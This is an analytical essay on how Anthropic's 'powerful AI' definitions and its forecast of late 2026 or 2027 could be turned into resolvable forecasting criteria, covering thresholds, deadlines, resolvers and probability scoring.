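# Turning Anthropic's "powerful AI" forecast into criteria that can be checked

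## The definition of powerful AI and what a checkable forecast needs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the term "powerful AI" in an October 2024 essay to describe a future AI system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could run in millions of copies at once. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that such a system, which it described with a somewhat different list of abilities, could emerge around late 2026 or 2027. As of December 2026, that period is under way. To judge whether the forecast came true, people first have to settle which text counts, by what date the system must exist, how much it must be able to do, what would count as evidence and who decides.

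Amodei began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, as he recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He later led research at OpenAI, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees. Because Anthropic talks so much about the dangers of AI, people sometimes took him for a pessimist, and he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) partly to correct that impression. The essay describes what could go right in five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning. Its best-known prediction is that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

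That prediction started from the definition of powerful AI, which Amodei called "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting". He thought the system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and for the sake of the essay he assumed it would come reasonably soon. He also assumed the definition, "even though there is room for disagreement on this". This was precise enough for an argument about the following decade, because the case for faster medical progress hardly changes if the system arrives in autumn rather than spring, or is a little weak in one field. But whether a forecast with a date attached comes true can depend on those details.

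### The October 2024 definition

Amodei avoids the more common term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype. He offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another name for what he means. The system he has in mind is probably similar in form to today's large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It might also have a different architecture, consist of several interacting models or come out of a different kind of training. What makes it powerful AI is a set of six properties:

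1. In "pure intelligence" it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across "most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult codebases from scratch.
2. It has all the interfaces of a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through them it can take and give directions, order materials, direct experiments, and watch and make videos, all with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
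3. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carry them out on its own, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design robots or equipment for its own use.
5. The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software holds it up.
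6. The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups of copies specially trained for particular jobs.

Amodei summed up the whole as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In a footnote, he defines intelligence as a general ability to solve problems in many domains, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, and he leaves open whether this is one ability or several. In another, he says that the AI systems of 2024 already worked at about the speed he describes, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps 20. At least one part of the definition was therefore already met when he wrote it.

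The other parts vary in how easily an outsider could check them. Anyone can time a model. The number of copies that a training cluster could run can be calculated, but most of the figures needed are internal to companies. The third property specifies a length of task but no success rate, and a system that finishes a week's work one time in three is very different from one that nearly always does. The second property requires the system to be better than the most capable people in the world at everything a remote worker does, including making videos. The usual short summaries leave this requirement out, though it appears stricter than being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The definition also has no rule for a system with five of the six properties. The natural reading is that all six must hold, since Amodei describes one model that has them all.

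Amodei has kept the same definition since 2024. He repeated it word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the risks of powerful AI, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) still uses the term and links it to the 2024 text.

### What makes a forecast resolvable

Researchers who study forecasting have long complained about predictions that no event could contradict. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. They also write that forecasters whose predictions seem wrong often defend themselves by saying that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Their remedy was to have people give numerical probabilities for well-specified questions and then score the answers. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won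 a tournament that the US intelligence community ran on more than 200 such questions, on topics from oil prices to leadership changes in Russia.

To score a forecast, someone must be able to resolve each question, which means using rules written beforehand to declare whether the event happened. Much of the practical knowledge about writing those rules comes from forecasting websites. Metaculus, one of the largest, has volunteers submit probabilities and build up a record of accuracy. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* and *Question Approval Checklist* together cover everything a forecast about powerful AI would need.

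A checkable forecast first needs a fixed text. Metaculus tells question writers to define their terms and not to worry about being pedantic, and it strongly discourages changes once people have begun to forecast. A question's headline should claim neither more nor less than the detailed rules beneath it. According to a comment in the online discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, traders on the exchange Kalshi lost money on a market whose headline didn't match its rules. The commenter adds that it is very hard to write rules that are unambiguous and also match the headline.

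The deadline should be a calendar date. Metaculus accepts "September 26, 2021" but not "in this century", because people may read the question years after it was written. A firm date also keeps forecasters from defending a missed forecast by saying the event will happen eventually.

A small difference in the threshold can also change the answer. *Best practices for question writing*, an online guide to technical forecasting questions, gives the example of asking when machines will be able to do 100% of jobs. A question about 99.999% of jobs could have a very different answer, since a few odd occupations may be hard to automate for reasons that nobody cares about.

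A checkable forecast needs observable evidence, preferably figures that a reliable public source publishes regularly, with a substitute named in case that source disappears. It also needs to name a resolver, the person or body that applies the rules. Metaculus gives that role to its administrators or an outside publication, never to the question's author. It normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, though it makes exceptions for important ones. It also discourages questions that depend on a particular person saying particular words, because people under pressure to make a statement tend to use vaguer language. That advice counts against the simplest test for powerful AI, which would be to wait for Anthropic to announce it.

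Even careful rules leave some cases unclear. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of lab-grown animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" meant, or whether a company's test kitchen that gave the food away might count. The bettors went to an arbiter, who was still unsure of the verdict after giving it. A platform can instead void such a question, but that wastes the forecasters' work. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* gives question writers two options. They can write the details in advance, or they can state principles and a procedure and settle the details when a case comes up. For powerful AI, the second option has an obvious drawback, because whoever fills in the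 details in 2027 will know which reading makes the forecast true.

Tetlock proposed the Clairvoyance Test as a quick check on whether a question is ready. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could tell, from the criteria alone, whether the event happened. Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example that has trouble passing. A clairvoyant who saw everything the AI did would still need a definition of "goal" to answer it.

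An easy question to check is whether a named AI model will score at least 80% on a named test before January 1, 2028, according to the results page of the organisation that runs the test. The question supplies the text, date, threshold, source and resolver, and someone outside the field could look up the answer in a few minutes. It still needs a rule for what happens if the organisation stops publishing results.

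The clairvoyant would have more trouble judging whether a system is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". Laureates differ enormously, and most won the prize for a particular discovery, often decades earlier, not for a measured level of ability. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, programming or engineering, three of the five fields that Amodei names. The comparison could rest on an exam, a set of research problems, other scientists' opinions or actual discoveries, and the result might depend on which is used. The phrase still gives most readers a fair idea of the level Amodei has in mind, and some systems plainly fall short of it, while imaginable ones plainly exceed it. Systems in between are hard to classify, and a forecast with a near deadline may well have to be decided on one of those.

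### How criteria fail

A vague phrase can be replaced with a measurable proxy, but Gil warns that a perfectly clear question can still miss what the person asking it wanted to know. The proxy can be met without the event that person cared about having happened, or the reverse.

A question's criteria can be met even though the event they stand for has not happened. *Best practices for question writing* adapts an example from the Good Judgment Project about whether an incident in the politically contested South China Sea will cause loss of life by 2018. A fatal accident in which a warship ran over a fishing boat would make the answer yes, even though the question is meant to cover military clashes. The guide's other example is whether a government will nationalise an AI lab. If the United States took over Ford for reasons related to car manufacturing, the answer would technically be yes because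 Ford has a research division for self-driving cars.

People can also read too much into a sound criterion. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalled a question on whether Swiss or French medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters instead considered whether Israel had killed him, and put the probability of finding polonium too low. Investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways. Similarly, a high score on a hard science exam is evidence about how well an AI system answers exam questions, but people may treat it as settling whether the system could run a research programme. Incentives make this worse, because AI developers have good reason to aim at well-known tests, and a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it (Goodhart's law).

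The opposite failure occurs when the event happens but the criteria are not met. Gil describes a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile that left North Korean airspace by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it on national security grounds. Tradesports resolved the contract as no. The rule was sensible, since the department's reports usually match actual missile launches.

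Forecasts about AI can fail in this way for several reasons. A company could build a system that qualifies but keep it for internal use, so that it never appears in public test results. An organisation could retire the test named in the criteria. Developers might also not attempt the task. *Best practices for question writing* describes a question about when AI would play the video game Angry Birds better than people. So few teams entered the yearly competition that the answer depended on whether anyone competent took an interest, and hardly at all on how difficult the game was.

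Guarding against one of these failures tends to make the other more likely. If the criteria for powerful AI require a win in every field, week-long tasks without a single error and confirmation from three independent bodies, a yes will be convincing, but powerful AI could exist for a year before the criteria are met. It would meet looser criteria sooner, but systems that fall well short of it would meet them too. Gil sees a case for deliberately leaving some ambiguity, provided that everyone trusts the arbiter to follow the spirit of the question. But forecasters then have to predict how the arbiter will rule as well as what will happen.

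Metaculus also recommends splitting questions that fail the Clairvoyance Test into narrower ones. In place of "Will the US decline as a world power?" it suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking by economic output, whether the dollar will cease to be the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of output. People can look up the answer to each of these, but someone still has to decide how many yes answers would count as decline. Anyone who splits powerful AI into its properties and tests them one at a time has to make the same kind of decision.

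## What Anthropic's 2025 submission requires

On March 6, 2025, Anthropic sent ten pages of recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked the public for ideas about a national AI Action Plan. Under the heading "What we mean by 'powerful AI'", Anthropic (2025) listed four properties that such systems will have:

1. Their intellectual capabilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
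2. They can use every interface available to a person doing digital work today. They take in and produce text, audio and video, operate a mouse and keyboard on their own, and browse the internet.
3. They can reason through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification and feedback when needed, as a highly capable employee would.
4. They can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

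The dated forecast comes two sentences after this list, so this list is most directly tied to it. But Anthropic also refers readers to Amodei's 2024 essay for a fuller account and borrows its phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", so someone could argue that the essay's longer list still applies. The choice matters because the 2024 list is harder to satisfy.

### The versions compared

Anthropic used the same four properties in the web post that announced the submission. Amodei repeated the 2024 list in January 2026, offering it as a way of "being precise about what level of AI we are talking about". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Policy* page described powerful AI in only one sentence.

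| | Amodei, October 2024 and January 2026 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Anthropic's policy page, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | "smarter than" a Nobel Prize winner | "matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners | "smarter than" Nobel Prize winners |
| Breadth | "most relevant fields" | "most disciplines" | "many fields" |
| Fields named | biology, programming, mathematics, engineering, writing | biology, computer science, mathematics, engineering | none |
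| Sample achievements | unsolved theorems, extremely good novels, difficult codebases | none | none |
| Interfaces | all those of a person working virtually | all those of a person doing digital work today | no mention |
| Skill in using them | above the most capable humans in the world | no mention | no mention |
| Autonomy | does tasks that take hours, days or weeks | reasons through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks | works on complex, novel scientific challenges for days or weeks |
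| Physical control | existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment | laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools | no mention |
| Copies | millions, working separately or together | no mention | no mention |
| Speed | roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | no mention | no mention |

Most of the changes between 2024 and 2025 make the definition easier to meet. A system now only has to match a Nobel Prize winner, not surpass one. It no longer has to write well or produce an extremely good novel, and it must be able to use a computer, but not necessarily well. The 2025 version also drops the requirements for copies and speed, which were the only ones with numbers.

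Other changes make the test harder, or could. In 2024, physical control was already a separate item, but only as a qualification to the system's lack of a body. Anthropic made it a plain requirement and added manufacturing tools. Replacing programming with computer science could make the test harder, since a system can be an outstanding programmer without contributing much to the theory of computation. "Disciplines" may also include subjects such as law and history that "relevant fields" would exclude, though the effect depends on how one counts "most".

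The policy page is even looser about breadth, since it refers to many fields rather than most, and forty out of a hundred could count as many. It is stricter about the work itself, because novel scientific challenges are more demanding than complex tasks in general. The sentence containing this wording introduces a long page about Anthropic's policy positions, and there is little reason to treat it as a replacement for either list.

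### Matching a Nobel Prize winner

Outsiders can observe a system's answers, proofs and designs. As with "smarter than", the rules would have to specify which laureates set the standard, and also whether each competes only in their own subject. In one possible test, the system and the laureates would get the same research problems, time and budget, and specialists would judge the results without knowing who produced them.

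A test for "matching" has a statistical problem that a test for "smarter than" avoids. If the judges prefer the system's work in 45 of 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with both equality and a clear human lead. The rules would have to state in advance how large a shortfall still counts as a match.

### Using a computer like a remote worker

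Part of the interface property is easy to check, because anyone with access to a system can see whether it accepts speech, produces video or moves a cursor. Anthropic's use of "today" also limits the test to interfaces that existed in March 2025, so a device invented later can't make it harder.

If "all" is read strictly, one common program that the system can't operate is enough to disqualify it. Anthropic also gives no required success rate, so a system that completes an online purchase one time in five arguably has the ability to do it. It is also unclear whether a language model that passes requests for video to a separate program counts as one system with that program. Amodei's 2024 definition allows for several interacting models, and Anthropic's plural "systems" seems to allow for them too.

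A reasonable test would draw a random sample of tasks from the jobs of people who work remotely, including phone calls, video meetings and work in unfamiliar software. The system would get the same accounts and permissions as a new employee, so that testers don't mistake a website's block on automated visitors for a lack of ability. The 2025 list would require the system to succeed about as often as ordinary workers. The 2024 list would require it to beat the best person in the world at each kind of task, and testers would struggle to recruit those people for comparison.

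### Working for days or weeks

Anthropic's wording on autonomy is ambiguous. The hours, days or weeks it mentions could be the time an experienced person would need for the task or the time the AI spends working without human involvement, and the choice changes the result by a large factor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points this out about the 2024 version in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025).

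A model that works at ten times human speed would finish a person's 40-hour week of work in four hours. If it ran without a break for seven days, it would do 1,680 hours of human work, or about 42 working weeks. Measuring the AI's own time can also make the requirement too easy, since a slow system could spend a week on something a person would finish in a morning. The 2025 phrase "over extended periods" suggests the AI's own time more strongly than the 2024 phrase about tasks that take weeks "to complete". But human working time is the better measure for a test, because it reflects how much work gets done.

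Anthropic also changed the wording from doing tasks to reasoning through them. Under a literal reading, a system could satisfy the 2025 version by thinking about a problem for a week and reaching the wrong answer. The comparison with a highly capable employee makes that reading implausible, since employers expect results.

The evaluation group METR already measures something close to this property. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that METR had assessed Claude Opus 4.5 at about four hours with 50% reliability. Later models have much longer time horizons.

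The choice of success rate matters a great deal. In November 2025 Greenblatt extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and projected tasks of 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only three hours at 80%. A model on that trend would pass a test with day-long tasks if the test required 50% success, but would fall far short if it required 80%.

The result also depends on which people are timed. METR uses contractors, and Greenblatt guesses that a model's time horizon on engineering work inside an AI company is about half what METR's tests show. He also says that AI often takes more than a year to get from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. Anthropic's "highly capable employee" is presumably somewhere between a decent professional and the best one, but Anthropic doesn't say how close to the best.

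A test of this property could give the system one attempt at each of a set of projects from several disciplines, each of which would take a capable employee a week. The people who commissioned the work would decide whether they could use it. The rules would need to set a minimum success rate, say 80%, and limit how much help the system may ask for. Greenblatt's own criteria for automating AI research allow rare questions about trade-offs between priorities, or other human involvement so rare that it doesn't hold up the work.

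### Controlling equipment

On the weakest reading of the physical-control property, a system only has to send commands to a laboratory robot, which an ordinary computer program can do, as can any AI model connected to the robot. On the strongest reading, it must run an unfamiliar laboratory or factory remotely and handle whatever goes wrong. Anthropic doesn't indicate how much of the setup people may do or how varied the equipment must be. The property covers only control "through digital connections", so the system doesn't have to use a microscope that has no link to a computer.

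Amodei's other remarks support both looser and stricter readings of the requirement to control machines. In the 2024 essay, he writes that a virtual biologist could run experiments by controlling robots "or simply telling humans which experiments to run". On that view, direct control hardly matters, because human assistants can do the work instead. In January 2026, he counted self-driving cars among the robotic infrastructure that the system could take over, which suggests a much wider range of machines. Greenblatt left this requirement out when he quoted the 2024 list, as one of a few items that seemed less relevant, and his criteria cover only work that people can do remotely.

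One test would give the system the manuals for an unfamiliar automated laboratory and ask it to carry out a published procedure there. During the run, testers would introduce a fault, such as a blocked pipette. They would compare the system's performance with that of a trained technician using the same remote connection. The 2025 wording also covers robots and manufacturing tools, so the system would need to pass similar trials with those.

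### Counting copies and measuring speed

The number of copies that a computing cluster can run is roughly its total text output divided by the output each copy must produce. The output per copy depends on how fast the copies are supposed to work. Two million copies do the work of 20 million people at 10 times human speed, and of 200 million at 100 times. The 2024 definition therefore allows a tenfold range in total labour for any fixed number of copies, and "millions" is itself imprecise.

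Amodei has since used other numbers, in a thought experiment in the January 2026 essay. He imagines a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He writes that AI can work hundreds of times faster than humans, but then has this country take only ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes. He uses these figures to illustrate a danger and doesn't present them as changes to the definition, but they suggest that he never meant the original numbers as exact limits.

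The 2024 requirement concerns what the training hardware could run, so nobody has to actually run millions of copies. An outsider could make a rough estimate from the cluster's electricity supply. Anthropic projected in the submission that training a single leading model would need about five gigawatts by 2027. Divided among two million copies, that is 2.5 kilowatts each, about as much as an electric kettle uses. A system that needed a hundred times that much power per copy would not meet the requirement.

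The copies requirement therefore limits cost indirectly, and neither list contains any other limit on cost. Under the 2025 list, a system could qualify even if each week of its work cost more than a laureate earns in a year.

It would be better to test speed by timing complete tasks against a skilled person than by measuring how quickly a model reads and writes a page. Amodei based his figure on page speed, and noted that larger models tend to be slower and better chips faster, two effects that had roughly cancelled out. But page speed may mislead, because a model that writes 50 pages of reasoning before it answers can write each page quickly and still take a long time to finish the task. The clock would have to stop while the system waits for a chemical reaction or a slow website, because Amodei makes an exception for such delays.

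### A system that meets one list and fails the other

Suppose a company builds a system that does research as well as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, but no better. It uses a computer about as well as an average office worker. It can carry out a three-week project, asking a few sensible questions along the way, and it can run an automated laboratory. It works at human speed, and the hardware that trained it can run 5,000 copies.

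This system has all four of the 2025 properties. It fails the 2024 list because it is not smarter than the laureates, does not use a computer better than the most capable humans, works too slowly, and exists in too few copies. Even if the company improved it until it surpassed every laureate and every office worker, it would still fail on copies and speed.

The missing copies would matter to the 2024 essay's argument, because Amodei thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented, creative researchers. Five thousand more would be enough to staff a very large research institute, but the 2024 definition implies at least 20 million.

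Anthropic kept the phrase "country of geniuses" in 2025, but that seems a weak basis for bringing back a requirement that Anthropic left out. The phrase comes after the list of properties, and Anthropic introduces it as "a useful conceptual framework". It also contains no number. A defender of the stricter reading could argue that 5,000 geniuses are not a country, but some real countries have only about ten thousand inhabitants.

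Greenblatt's criteria depend partly on the numbers the 2025 submission omits. Because Amodei describes many fast copies, Greenblatt infers that powerful AI could do a substantial part of the remote white-collar work in America, perhaps more than 25%. The imagined system could not do that much work, so someone who accepts only the 2025 list would have to drop the inference. Greenblatt's other criteria, which concern the kinds of work AI can do, would be less affected.

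### A test or an explanation for officials

Anthropic probably did not write the list as a test. It was arguing for government action on matters such as export controls and electricity supply, and officials needed some idea of the technology that made the action urgent. Anthropic also used the term "powerful AI" loosely. It calls for better security because "the next generations of powerful AI models" will be valuable targets for theft, which implies that earlier generations of powerful AI models already exist. In the conclusion it switches to "extremely powerful AI technology".

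In the same document, Anthropic gives exact figures when it wants officials to apply a rule, but its list of properties has no figures of this kind. Anthropic asks the government to build 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027. It also asks for a lower limit on the size of chip orders that certain countries can place without review. That limit was then 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million.

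Anthropic's 2026 proposals follow the same pattern and don't use the property list to decide which companies or models the law should cover. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. In an accompanying essay, Amodei also proposes mandatory testing for models above a certain amount of computing power.

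The government does not seem to have supplied its own definition. The White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) complained that the plan did not address AGI or superintelligence.

The list still matters to the forecast. Anthropic wrote that powerful AI systems "will have the following properties" and then told the government when they could appear, so officials were entitled to expect something like the systems described. But treating the list as an explanation means reading it less strictly. A system that can't operate one obscure program would fail a literal test of "all interfaces", but that would hardly show that Anthropic had misinformed anyone. An inability to work on its own for more than an afternoon would be a much more serious departure from the description.

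### If "powerful AI" is a range

Greenblatt raises the possibility that "powerful AI" covers a broad range of ability, and that the forecast refers to the first systems at the bottom of the range while the 2024 list describes the middle or the top. He thinks this is unlikely, because Anthropic gave a similar description right beside the forecast in 2025. In his view, it would be rather misleading to describe one level of ability to the government while predicting another.

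His argument is a good reason not to count a system that falls far below the 2025 list. It is a weaker reason to require the full 2024 list, because the two descriptions differ more than he suggests. The 2025 list could itself be the lower edge of the range, with the 2024 description of many fast geniuses higher up.

Amodei's own wording gives some support to the idea of a range. In June 2026 he wrote that AI could develop into "the full country of geniuses" in the years Congress takes to act, and the word "full" suggests there could be a partial one. The 2024 essay reads more as if he had a fixed level in mind. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume 5 to 10 years with a million AIs only slightly smarter than the smartest humans, without arguing that progress would stop there. Amodei does say in a footnote that powerful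 AI would probably help build even more powerful AI, though with less effect than people might imagine.

The lower edge matters more the longer AI takes to get from the bottom of the range to the top. If that takes two months, a forecast that spans more than a year would be judged nearly the same way on either reading. But Greenblatt thinks one to four years might separate the full automation of engineering at AI companies from powerful AI as he defines it. If so, anyone who put the lower edge at automated engineering could declare the forecast correct years before a system met Greenblatt's definition.

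A range also needs a written minimum, and the 2025 list is the only one Anthropic has published. Without a minimum, a supporter of the forecast could count almost any impressive system as the beginning of powerful AI, and a critic could dismiss the same system for falling short of the 2024 description. The 2025 list is the most defensible minimum, and the 2024 requirements for copies and speed could be a separate, stricter question.

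## When the forecast falls due and how probable it was said to be

Amodei and Anthropic have given dates for powerful AI many times since October 2024. Those dates imply deadlines ranging from April 2027 to January 2029, and the wording varies from "could" to "will". Anyone scoring the forecast therefore has to choose which statement to score, as well as which list of properties to use.

### The dated statements

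In the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. He gave no latest date, so its arrival in 2040 would not contradict this forecast.

Anthropic's statements in March 2025 were bolder but inconsistent. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic anticipated that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but on the first page of the same document it wrote, without qualification, that the technology "will be built during this Administration". In the web post announcing the submission, it wrote "we expect" of such systems and gave the date as "late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic attributed this expectation to Amodei's essay, but he had written only that it could happen. Greenblatt points out the discrepancy in his post for Redwood Research and finds the web post much stronger than Anthropic's other statements.

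Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same dates in an interview with the news site Politico that month. Simon Willison's blog post *Politico* quotes him as saying "we have this notion" that powerful AI systems "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027. A notion is much weaker than a plan or an expectation, so it is hard to tell how confident Clark was when he said "will". According to Greenblatt, Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like this view.

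Amodei's own statements in 2026 are more cautious. In January he wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further out. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we could have" it "in one to two years" (Fortune, 2026). In June he wrote that "we are likely to get" it if the scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer". The scaling laws are the observed pattern that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power. "Likely" is stronger than "could", but the June forecast is conditional on that pattern continuing.

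News reports sometimes leave out the qualifications. *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news report on the January essay, gave the figure of one to two years but omitted that it could take much longer.

| Date | Source | Words on timing | Deadline implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, essay | "could come as early as 2026" | none |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | literally none; more naturally December 31, 2027 |
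| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "will be built during this Administration" | January 20, 2029 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, web post | "we expect", in "late 2026 or early 2027" | April 30 or June 30, 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei, essay | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | literally none; more naturally January 2028 |
| February 2026 | Amodei, quoted by Fortune | "could have" it "in one to two years" | literally none; more naturally February 2028 |
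| June 2026 | Amodei, essay | "likely" if scaling continues "a year or two longer" | June 2028, if the scaling laws hold |

### Which windows are open

As of early December 2026, none of these deadlines has passed. The late-2026 part of the forecast has less than four weeks left.

The end of 2027 is the fairest deadline for the submission's forecast. Read literally, the submission has no deadline either, because "as soon as" marks an earliest date. But Anthropic was telling officials what to prepare for and when, and few of them would have taken "late 2026 or 2027" to include 2035.

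"Early 2027" is vaguer. Greenblatt takes it to mean the first third of the year, through April 30, but accepts the first half as a charitable reading. He would call the forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously could not do any of the three kinds of work that he thinks powerful AI could take over. If they could do only one of the three by then, the forecast would be neither clearly false by his rule nor true.

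The rules also have to define what must happen by the deadline. Anthropic used "emerge" and "built", and Greenblatt doesn't read the forecast as a promise of public release. In his sketch of how it might come true, he counts powerful AI as built once its training is finished. That fits "built" well and "emerge" reasonably well. It makes more sense to treat the dates as a limit, so that a system finished in August 2026 would count even though the forecast said "late 2026", since a warning that a technology is coming soon isn't wrong if it comes sooner.

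The web post is the best candidate for scoring because it states what Anthropic expected and gives both a start and an end to the forecast period. The submission is more official and allows six more months. Both could be scored, with deadlines of June 30, 2027 for the web post and December 31, 2027 for the submission, as long as nobody decides afterwards which was the real forecast.

### Why a forecast needs a probability

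Anthropic gave no numerical probability in any of its March 2025 statements. Greenblatt takes "we expect" to mean more than 50% and "could" to mean a substantial chance, perhaps more than 25%. He thinks that "will be built during this Administration" implies about an 80% chance by January 2029. For his analysis, he assumes that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance by early 2027.

Without a stated probability, Anthropic could defend its forecast whether or not powerful AI arrives by June 2027. If it arrives, Anthropic could claim a success because it expected this. If it doesn't, Anthropic could point out that it told the government only what "could" happen.

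Two people could instead have given probabilities for the same event and deadline. One might say 50%, the figure Greenblatt assumes for Anthropic, and the other 6%, Greenblatt's own estimate, which is based mainly on trends in the length of task that AI can complete. Dividing the probability one person gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it would show whose forecast the outcome supports.

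If powerful AI arrives in time, the result favours the first forecaster, who gave it a 50% chance, over the second, who gave it 6%, by about 8 to 1 (0.50/0.06). If it doesn't arrive in time, the result favours the second by about 1.9 to 1 (0.94/0.50). Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should put 89% on the first forecaster's view of AI if it arrives in time, and 65% on the second's if it doesn't.

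Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

| | Brier score at 50% | Brier score at 6% | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives in time | 0.25 | 0.8836 | the 50% forecaster, about 8 to 1 |
| It does not arrive in time | 0.25 | 0.0036 | the 6% forecaster, about 1.9 to 1 |

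The first forecaster gets 0.25 whatever happens. The second gets either a nearly perfect score or a very bad one, and does better than the first on average if the true chance is below 28%.

A miss would therefore be weak evidence against someone who said 50%. Greenblatt agrees that people shouldn't draw strong conclusions from a miss alone, since events with a 50% chance often fail to happen. The evidence would be even weaker if Anthropic had meant 25%, because the ratio would then be 0.94/0.75, or about 1.25 to 1. People can learn much about a forecaster only from a series of forecasts. Four independent misses at 50%, against a rival who said 6% each time, would give a combined ratio of about 12 to 1.

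The comparison also works only if both forecasters mean the same thing by "powerful AI". Greenblatt's 6% applies to his own demanding criteria, and someone could accept that figure while giving a 50% chance to a system that meets only the 2025 list. He also published it in November 2025, eight months after Anthropic's submission, so he had seen more progress. A fair comparison would use forecasts from the same date.

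Amodei and Clark have given numbers for other claims. In the February interview with Patel, Amodei gave a 90% chance of a country of geniuses in a datacenter within ten years, which can be scored in 2036 at the latest. Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to a May edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Clark's forecast is much better than the ones about powerful AI because it has a date and a minimum probability, though "fully" would need to be defined.

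Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built" during a presidential term that ends only three weeks after Clark's deadline. If powerful AI must be able to carry out AI research without human help, as Greenblatt infers, Clark can hardly think it more likely by his deadline than a model that trains its successor, which he puts at "more than 60%". That could mean 80%, but it still expresses less certainty than "will".

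### When the date moves

The forecast wait for powerful AI did not get shorter in the twenty months from October 2024 to June 2026. In October 2024, the earliest date in Amodei's essay was a little over a year away. The forecast wait was one to two years in January 2026 and still a year or two in June 2026.

This is less damaging to the submission than it looks. One to two years from January 2026 is almost exactly the calendar year 2027, which Anthropic had already included in "late 2026 or 2027". The range in the June essay ends about six months after that. The web post's forecast is harder to reconcile with the June essay, because someone who still expected powerful AI by June 2027 would have had little reason to write "a year or two longer" in June 2026. Amodei also introduced the January figure with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", as if nothing had changed. In that 2024 essay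 the early date was 2026, but the same interval counted from January 2026 ends in 2027 or 2028.

A forecaster can keep moving the date and still be honest. Suppose someone believes an invention has a 50% chance of arriving in any given year. Each January they can sincerely say that it may well come within a year or two. But if three years pass without it, an outcome they gave only a 12.5% chance has occurred, and this should count against them. They can revise the date as often as they like, as long as the old forecasts stay on the record.

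The probability should also fall as the deadline approaches if no system has qualified. Greenblatt reasons that anyone who gave powerful AI more than a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027 must have thought it could easily come sooner, and presumably gave it more than a 25% chance of arriving before October 2026. If a forecaster started with exactly 50% and 25%, and October came with no qualifying system and no other new evidence, the forecast for early 2027 should drop to 33%, because only 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points cover dates before the deadline.

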